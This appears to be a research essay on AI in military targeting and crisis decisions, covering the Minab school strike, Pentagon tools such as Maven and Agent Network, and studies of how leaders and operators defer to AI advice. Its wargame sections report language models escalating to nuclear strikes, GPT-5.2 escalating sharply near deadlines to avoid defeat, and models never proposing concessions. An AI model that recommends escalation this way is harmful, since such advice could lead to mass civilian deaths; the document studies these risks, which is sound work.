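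The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released the report, and advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted to hold it until after the November elections (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

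Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. By their account, the mistake was years old. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard military compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site entered Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

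The officials also blamed an over-reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it's unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. This suggests Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February, although some of its users thought it did.

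Earlier accounts blamed people rather than AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the strike to people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) notes that American strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 misidentified civilians in 2021, before the military was using language models to find targets. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. People let the database go out of date, and there is no public evidence that an AI chose the school on its own. But Maven recommended the site based on the outdated data, and some of the staff trusted it to catch the mistake. How much this contributed to the strike is unknown while the report remains secret.

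The short time available made the error harder to catch. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and officials said that this order reduced the time for finalising targets. With Maven, staff prepared lists of proposed targets in several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The administration had set the deadline itself. Surprise has real military value against ships and launchers that can move, but planners could much more easily have delayed a strike on a building to check it again.

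More time alone would not have been enough, however. A reviewer who spent an hour on an old file would still have seen a military compound, while one with a recent image might have noticed the playground in seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem, because its check relied on the same broken transponder that had caused the computer's error.

Hegseth had also cut roughly 90 percent of the Pentagon staff whose job was to look for civilians near targets, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and it is uncertain whether one would have warned of the danger to civilians.

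### Options within seconds

Newer tools propose actions to commanders as well as targets. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which connects AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to its intelligence and operational systems. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the agents scan these systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Humans keep authority over targeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon is developing Agent Network with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and South America, and that the first uses include "predictive targeting".

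It is not clear how well Agent Network works. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had said nothing about their status.

A trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025 gives some idea of what such tools can do. An AI system and human planners both worked out courses of action for a complex operation. An article in War on the Rocks on military headquarters gives the results:

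| | Time | Plans rated viable |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | under 1 minute | 97 percent |
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48 percent |

A plan counted as viable if it could work within constraints such as the available fuel and forces, which does not show that the plan was wise. The vendor had also cleaned and standardised the data beforehand and translated the written material for the software, which no one may have time to do in a crisis. The trial lasted two weeks, and an operator who took part called the machine's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. These planners caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

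Plans still need review even if 97 percent of them are workable. If each plan has an independent 3 percent chance of being unworkable, a commander who receives ten has about a one in four chance of getting at least one unworkable plan.

### What armies do with the time they save

Supporters of these tools argue that they give people more time for judgement. If software produces plans in one minute instead of 19, a commander with 20 minutes can spend the rest questioning them. The War on the Rocks article on headquarters predicts that officers will question analyses instead of building them. It also argues that a smaller staff is harder for an enemy to find and kill, because it needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals.

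Speed can also save lives more directly. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help the military compare scenarios to minimise casualties. No human team could decide in time which of hundreds of incoming drones and missiles to intercept, and with what. This argument is persuasive for defence, where wasting an interceptor usually does much less harm than missing an attack. Supporting the claim for bombing would require comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, and one terrible mistake cannot show whether the software increases or reduces them.

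Militaries can also use the extra minutes for more automated checks. The War on the Rocks article on oversight proposes a second AI that challenges every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Palantir's new function is a modest version of this, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check would help most if it used information that the first system had not.

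In Iran, the time that Maven saved seems to have gone mainly into striking more targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that the first day's pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who might have used some of the saved hours to look for schools. A government with the same software could have spent the saved time on checking targets instead. Careful review becomes more important as the number of strikes grows, since a process that wrongly approves one target in a thousand would produce about 13 mistaken strikes in a campaign of 13,000.

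Critics took this argument to Congress on 16 September, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI had helped to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

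Their concern applies even to a commander who takes review seriously. The War on the Rocks article on headquarters warns that officers may trust polished plans that they did not build and cannot easily check, and that an enemy could exploit this trust with decoys and false signals. Staff who stop planning for themselves may also lose the skill to spot a bad plan. Haste in introducing a tool can also lead to too little reliance on it. The Pentagon now requires its forces to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators who don't know how a model fails may learn to distrust it and work around it.

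### From commanders to heads of government

The Minab strike is good evidence that a military can keep every formal step of human approval and still hit a target that nobody has properly checked. The Lavender reports, if true, would be stronger evidence that people adopt AI recommendations automatically. In both cases, the pressure came largely from superiors who wanted more targets, and the people approving them often lacked the information or the incentive to refuse. Over-reliance usually rose only modestly under time limits in the laboratory experiments, but those participants had no superiors counting their approvals.

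A head of government, by contrast, does not approve hundreds of targets a day, so she is less likely to fall into a routine, and nobody judges her by how many she approves. She also faces different questions. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. The War on the Rocks article on oversight describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is lawful to kill but is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Maven can help find him, but deciding whether killing him is worth ending the talks is closer to the kind of decision that reaches a prime minister.

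In the Iran war, political leaders set the pace for their staffs and were not themselves rushed by AI. The accounts of Maven and Claude concern what to hit and how, and give no evidence that either system advised Donald Trump on whether to go to war. But a president who orders a thousand strikes in a day depends on checks he will never see, and his order can leave less time for them. The Pentagon's unreleased report might show whether anyone warned the White House of this risk before 28 February.

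## Language models in simulated crises with deadlines

In the laboratory experiments on hurried people, a time limit changed how closely participants followed the aid, but the aid's advice stayed the same. A language model, however, may give different advice if an officer types that the president has ten minutes to decide rather than six days. A leader who adopts whatever the model recommends would then suffer from that change as well as from her own haste.

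The first wargames with language models raised concerns about the models' advice even without a deadline. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and as far as nuclear use, and no pattern predicted when they would do so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

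### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, February 2026) reports a tournament in which one model behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. (This Payne studies strategy at King's College London and is not the author of the gambling experiments.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

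In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

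The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the computer would move that action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

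Nine games had no deadline except a general maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had an announced limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against themselves:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 → 200 |
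| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 → 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 → 180 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of its games with one. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline (17 percent, counting its game against itself twice) and in all of its games with one.

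The other two models acted about as aggressively with a deadline as without one. Claude won less often with a deadline, mainly because GPT-5.2, which had lost to it three times without one, beat it three times. So the tournament shows a large change in one model, but no general tendency of language models to escalate when time runs out.

Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in full nuclear war, but it did not choose that outcome in either. In one, it chose the final warning, and an accident moved that choice up one step. In the other, it acted with restraint for most of 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An accident moved that order up three steps, the most the rules allowed, to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war. Payne takes GPT-5.2's choices as a sign that its training still held it back from the last step. That is only mildly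 reassuring, because if a leader followed such advice, a single accident could still lead to the destruction of cities.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which reward harmless answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that certain defeat could overcome. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The rules of the game may be enough to explain the change. A side that is behind on the last turn will lose unless it escalates sharply, so it has little to lose by gambling. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason when it made a limited nuclear strike on the last turn of one game and won, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A real crisis has no final turn after which territory determines the winner, and a president has to live with the consequences.

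### Whether the deadline was the cause

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he concedes that he therefore cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of each scenario. The texts he gave the models show how much else differed:

| Scenario | Limit | What the models read | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies may defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
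| Power transition | None | A rising power challenges a declining one | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the end takes everything | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | The territory is vital, and the weaker side must rely on nuclear deterrence | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of the state, so "all options must be considered" | 725–1000 |
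| First strike | 15 turns | Whoever strikes first will probably survive | 950–1000 |

The resource race and the first-strike scenario both had a limit of 15 turns, but GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the first-strike scenario, where it was told to strike first. Two of the tournament's three full nuclear wars happened in that scenario, on turns 4 and 5, at least ten turns before the limit. The scenario's wording probably contributed more to those wars than the deadline did.

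Payne argues that the models behaved too consistently across scenarios for the scenario texts alone to explain their behavior, and some of his evidence supports this. The resource-race text never mentioned nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 still used them. In the regime-survival game that ended in nuclear war, the text was the same on turn 19 as on turn 1, and GPT-5.2 held back until almost the end. Half of the twelve deadline games finished within two turns of the limit. But a player who waits may also be losing ground, so the effect of an approaching deadline is hard to separate from that of a worsening position.

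Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds that did not enforce the deadline. Those rounds would be nearly the right comparison for judging the deadline's effect, but he gives no figures for them, and his list of open-ended games does not include the scenario.

The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread randomly across its twelve games against other models, all six would have been in the deadline games about 3 percent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show which feature of those games mattered. Newer models have since replaced all three models that played, as Payne expected.

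The models also played leaders rather than advising them. A model that has to win a game may choose differently from one that drafts options for a president. But their avoidance of concessions would matter in either role. In 329 turns of play, no model chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. Kennedy's private assurance in October 1962 about the missiles in Turkey was a concession of this kind. An AI adviser that never proposed one could leave the best way out off a hurried president's list of options.

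### How much the advice varies without a deadline

To attribute a change in a model's advice to a deadline, researchers first need to know how much the advice varies when nothing relevant has changed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this with 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half concerned crises, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to recommend an action in each scenario five times, shuffling the order of the options each time. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using conventional or nuclear force.

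A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 percent of the time, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Some of this disagreement comes from the shuffling and from a setting that makes models vary their answers. An officer who asks once would still not know whether the next answer would be milder. Asking twenty times takes a computer very little time, so even a staff with ten minutes could see how much the answers vary.

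However, consistent answers are not enough reason to rely on a model's recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. All the models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average across the models, nuclear threats or strikes made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different doctrines and some threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

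Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This clearly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The small effect on GPT-5.2 is some evidence that the frightening texts do not fully explain its behaviour in Payne's tournament. This evidence is limited because a single multiple-choice question does not put the model in a losing position or reward it for escalating.

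Framing had a larger effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland. When the scenario stressed coercion, the escalation rate across eight models rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent, according to *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026).

The language of a question should matter even less than its framing, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that it can matter a great deal. He asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game about a scarce resource. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of situation and language. These are the shares of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch:

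| Position of the country it advised | Question in English | Question in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The language of the analysis affected launches more than the language of the question did. When Touchent told Sonnet to write its analysis of the winning position in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. When he gave it the same English question but told it to analyse in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Another Claude model had translated the prompts, which might have changed their tone, but this comparison used the same English question both times.

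Five of the nine models showed no such effect, mostly because they launched in nearly every condition. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was already winning. So its refusal to choose the last step in Payne's tournament was not a fixed limit, and may have depended on whether the opponent could retaliate.

### Turns, minutes and computing time

Payne set deadlines in turns, and the models went through all their steps of analysis on the last turn, just as on the first. They could take the approaching deadline into account, but it did not reduce their time for analysis. Language models may respond quite differently to a deadline in minutes.

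Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message took as much time as a person would need to speak it. When the agents learned the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations. When every message also stated how many seconds remained, they reached one in 32 percent. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time. The agents therefore knew how to bargain but could not keep track of time.

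People usually concede more as a deadline approaches, but these agents accepted fewer offers when the time limit was shorter. A model advising a government could make the same mistake and recommend holding out for better terms until an acceptable offer had expired. Holding out is nearly the opposite of GPT-5.2's last-minute escalation, and both could happen in the same crisis. Showing the remaining time affected models differently, so it would not reliably fix the problem.

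A short deadline can also cut off the model's reasoning. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. The system rejected a sample if the answer came too late. They collected answers under a 60-second limit and afterward worked out which would have arrived within 2.1 seconds, so the shorter limit could not have affected the model's answers. When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones, because it tended to reason longest where reasoning helped most.

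A leader with ten minutes can wait much longer than 2.1 seconds for an answer, but many staffs would query the same system in a crisis. In another experiment by the researchers, raising the number of simultaneous requests to a small model from 8 to 56 cut the share of answers that arrived within 45 seconds from 79 percent to 1 percent. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when the answer is late. The cautious default is less obvious in a missile alert than in a laboratory, where it is to reject the sample.

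*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that nearly all the language models it tested wrote less when the prompt said the matter was urgent. An officer who types "we have ten minutes" may therefore get a less thorough analysis, even though the model could have finished a longer one in that time.

### A test that varies only the deadline

To test whether a deadline changes a model's advice, researchers would have to give it the same crisis twice and change only how much time the leader has. Touchent's game could provide a rough first version of this test. In its prompt, a summit "in 1 round" will freeze the situation permanently, and Touchent never varied that number. Changing it to ten would show whether the model still recommends a launch when there is time to wait.

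A better test would state the deadline in minutes or days and control the model's computing time separately. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a worse recommendation came from the stated deadline or from the system cutting the model's reasoning short. The test should also let the model recommend waiting, asking for more information or making a concession.

Testing whether a deadline changes a model's recommendations requires many more answers than a tournament can provide. If a model recommended a nuclear threat 10 percent of the time with six days to decide and 20 percent with ten minutes, researchers would need about 200 independent answers to each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also need to test several different crises, since 200 answers about one crisis are little evidence of how the model would respond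 in another.

A shorter deadline should sometimes change a model's advice, since a plan that takes a week is useless if missiles will land in ten minutes. The most informative tests would use deadlines that should make no difference, such as a speech the leader has scheduled for tonight instead of next Tuesday while nothing changes on the ground. For harder cases, experienced officials could answer both versions as a comparison. Jensen and colleagues have no such human answers, but they describe a 2024 wargame of a US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

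Advice that changes with the deadline does harm only if the leader follows it, so some of the tests need human players. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom discussed with ChatGPT how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Participants liked its advice better than another person's, but neither kind changed how much they gave. Their decision depended on their own values and had no time limit or expert answer. A president trying to judge whether an attack is under way might be much easier to sway. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis with human players, giving them either ten minutes or an hour to decide and showing a model's advice to only some of them.

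## Whether a faster crisis would make heads of government defer

No public record describes a head of government who had minutes to decide and followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. Only argument and indirect evidence therefore support two steps of the original fear: that AI will leave leaders less time than they have now, and that leaders short of time will treat a recommendation much as operators and experimental subjects do.

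### Whether AI gives leaders time or takes it away

Suppose a government has 30 minutes of warning. Its staff needs 10 minutes for assessment, 5 to brief the leader and 5 to carry out her order, which leaves her 10 minutes to decide. An AI system that cuts the assessment to 2 minutes gives her 18. But the opponent may use AI too. If his forces can then strike with so little visible preparation that her warning shrinks to 20 minutes, she has only 8. The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments could both buy faster systems and regret it:

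| Minutes left to decide | Opponent no faster (30 minutes of warning) | Opponent faster (20 minutes of warning) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment without AI | 10 | 0 |
| Assessment with AI | 18 | 8 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the opponent does, the leader has 8 more minutes with the AI than without it. If the opponent reasons the same way, both governments adopt AI and each leader has 8 minutes, instead of the 10 each would have if neither adopted it.

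The result holds only if AI speeds up attackers more than defenders. If the opponent's AI cut her warning by 5 minutes instead of 10, she would have 13 minutes to decide, which is more than she had before either side had AI. Nobody has published measurements of these effects in a real crisis.

Writers who expect leaders to lose time have mostly worked without such data. According to Payne, one of them, Paul Scharre, warns of machines outpacing human deliberation, and another, James Johnson, argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signalling on which nuclear deterrence depends. Payne also cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less control over whether it is carried out. A government might therefore deliberately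 give up some of its leader's decision time.

How much decision time an opponent's AI could take away depends on the kind of attack. AI does not make a ballistic missile fly faster, so in a missile alert leaders should keep most of the minutes saved by faster assessment. The pessimists have a stronger case for conventional offensives, where much of the warning comes from watching the other side prepare. If software lets a staff plan an attack in an hour instead of a week, the defender has much less time to notice the preparations.

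AI can also give leaders more time by detecting the first sign of a crisis sooner. In October 1962, two days passed between the U-2's flight over Cuba and Kennedy's first briefing. Software that analyzed the film as soon as technicians had developed it might have given him another day. It would not have recovered the weeks lost earlier, when officials avoided sending flights over western Cuba.

Leaders and their staffs also decide how to use the time they have. In the Iran war, the American military seems to have used most of the time it saved to strike more targets. By contrast, in a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, participants reportedly delayed decisions while they questioned how the AI had reached its recommendations.

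### Machines that react to machines

Even if each government's AI saves time, two such systems could react to each other faster than people can follow. Stock markets have already had this problem. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices lost 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

The joint report of the two American market regulators traced the crash to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of selling by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to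 their holdings.

The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause broke the loop, although it was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong. It did not protect the rest of the market, where some shares went on to trade for a penny, and regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. The cause of the crash is still disputed. American prosecutors accused a trader in London of contributing to it with large orders that he intended to cancel.

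Two countries' military AI systems could form a similar loop. If one country's AI classifies a neighbour's higher alert as preparation for war and recommends a higher alert in response, the neighbour's AI may classify that response the same way. Something similar happened over several days in 1914, when countries answered each other's mobilisation orders with their own. A short pause might help here too, even before anyone understood the cause.

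But an exchange has authority over every buyer and seller, while no one can order two hostile governments to stop at the same moment, and the one that stops alone may be worse off. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's trades, but governments cannot undo an air strike. Markets also have a natural brake, because a share that has fallen too far attracts buyers who hope to profit.

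The analogy is also partly circular, because it holds only if leaders already approve each step automatically. The trading programs of 2010 could buy and sell without anyone's approval, but when leaders must approve each step, two governments can escalate only as fast as their leaders approve. The loop is more dangerous lower in the chain of command, where officers can raise alerts, jam radars or move ships on their own authority. A leader might then first hear of the crisis several steps into it.

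### Who follows an AI's advice

Researchers know more about how the public responds to AI in military tasks. In a 2022 survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

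Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single index and estimated how often people switched after hearing from the AI:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, at the peak | 25% |
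| Highest | 16% |

A typical head of government has heard a great deal about AI, has perhaps used it, and has never written a program, which would put her near the peak of the curve. The curve also suggests that a short introductory course could make a leader rely on AI more, and that only a longer one would make her rely on it less. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so other differences between respondents may explain the curve. The estimate for the highest level of knowledge also rests on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum and only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

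Switching also isn't the same as over-reliance, because the advice was right or wrong at random, so someone who switched often would have corrected some mistakes and made others. Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary citizens by pointing out that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". That argument supports applying the result to a Patriot crew, but not to a president.

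### Cadets who may become generals

The closest published comparison with future senior officers uses the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. These results come from the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide:

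| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Better aircraft recognition may explain part of the gap, but a clear gap remains in the third row, which adjusts for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain what remains, though they did not test this. The public had also answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and came from nine countries. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

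Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good automated advice, and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. But many of these supposed rejections may have been agreements. Kahn and colleagues counted about as many rounds as one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the person had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to switch. Agreement doesn't show whether someone relied on the AI, so counting it as rejection would make people look more sceptical of AI than they were.

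The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right, though trusting such an adviser more would be sensible outside a laboratory. A leader in a hurry would also have to rely on a description of the system's testing, probably from the officials who had bought it.

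### An AI in a simulated nuclear crisis

The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former officials and security experts, came closer to a leader's decision in a workshop on nuclear crises. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups of analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played the same crisis three times on a prototype computer simulation. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and false information made with AI. In the third, they also received AI-based warnings about where bias might affect the group's reasoning, but no recommendation on what to decide.

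Participants tended to accept the simulation's AI output when it matched what they already believed and to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. Few groups asked what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. One participant worried that leaders who saw a low estimated probability of war might take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

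The workshop is very weak evidence about real leaders and is more useful as a source of ideas to test. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how many people took part or what the groups decided in each round. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so changes in later rounds could come from practice. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, and many of the findings are participants' opinions about how leaders would behave.

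One such idea is that leaders mainly use AI to support what they already want to do. The pathologists in the earlier laboratory work favoured an AI that agreed with them, but a time limit weakened this preference. Researchers could test the idea by giving experienced officials a simulated crisis with a long or short deadline, recording which option each favours, and then showing them an AI recommendation for or against it.

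### How leaders differ from operators

Unlike a Patriot crew, which has to decide whether to fire at an object that may be about to hit it, a head of government can reject the choice she is given. She can ask why she has to decide today, telephone her opponent or do something nobody has proposed. Kennedy used this freedom on 27 October 1962, when he held back the attack that his advisers had already agreed on.

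Leaders also tend to have strong views and trust their own judgement, which should make them harder to sway. In the nine-country survey, each additional practice question people answered correctly made them about one percentage point less likely to switch. But leaders are often confident about matters where they have had no practice or feedback. Strong views also don't protect leaders from an AI that agrees with them. A president who already wants to strike isn't deferring to the software when it recommends a strike, but may stop listening to the people who object.

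The fear of blame could push leaders the other way. A leader who privately doubts an AI's recommendation may still follow it because she could not defend ignoring it. In August 2001 George W. Bush received an intelligence brief with the heading "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", and after the attacks that September his critics held it against him. An AI's warning would leave a similar record, perhaps with a stated probability. One participant in the European Leadership Network's workshop suggested that leaders might set diplomacy aside for fear of looking hesitant.

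Leaders usually have rival advisers, which is perhaps their most important protection against deferring to an AI. A foreign minister and a chief of staff can contradict each other, and both can contradict the AI. But a leader with ten minutes to decide may not have time to hear more than one of them, and if they have all consulted the same system, their agreement adds very little evidence that its recommendation is right.

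In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to several AI advisers at once. They asked 348 people recruited online to predict things like a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

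Each AI in the experiment was right 70 percent of the time. If three such advisers made their mistakes independently, they would all be right in 34.3 percent of cases and all be wrong in 2.7 percent, so a unanimous recommendation would be right about 93 percent of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, their unanimous recommendation would be right only 70 percent of the time. In the earlier example, where a mistaken strike was nine times as bad as a mistaken wait, a leader needed more than 90 percent certainty to strike. Three ministers who agree would give her that certainty if they had reached their views independently, but not if they had all read the same AI summary. She can't tell whether their views are independent by counting votes, but she could ask each minister where the information came from.

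### Alternatives that never reach the leader

Rival advisers are also of little use if software has removed the same alternatives from everyone's papers, because they would all be caught in the triage trap. Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which an AI monitored a hotel's security cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software did not recognise him and moved that camera's footage down its list. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that he had left, and then found him by his uneven walk.

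The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage still existed and something had prompted a second look. A prime minister would also need both. If an ambassador reported that the other side wanted to talk, and software ranked that report below 200 reports of troop movements, it would still be in the archive, but nothing in her briefing would prompt her to look for it.

Human staffs also filter what reaches a leader, and nobody could govern without them. Software that reads every report may miss less than a tired official who reads one in fifty. But when officials drop a colleague's proposal, he usually finds out and can object. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson knew that Kennedy was considering an air strike, so he could press for a peaceful solution. If software leaves out an option that nobody has proposed, no official will know to object.

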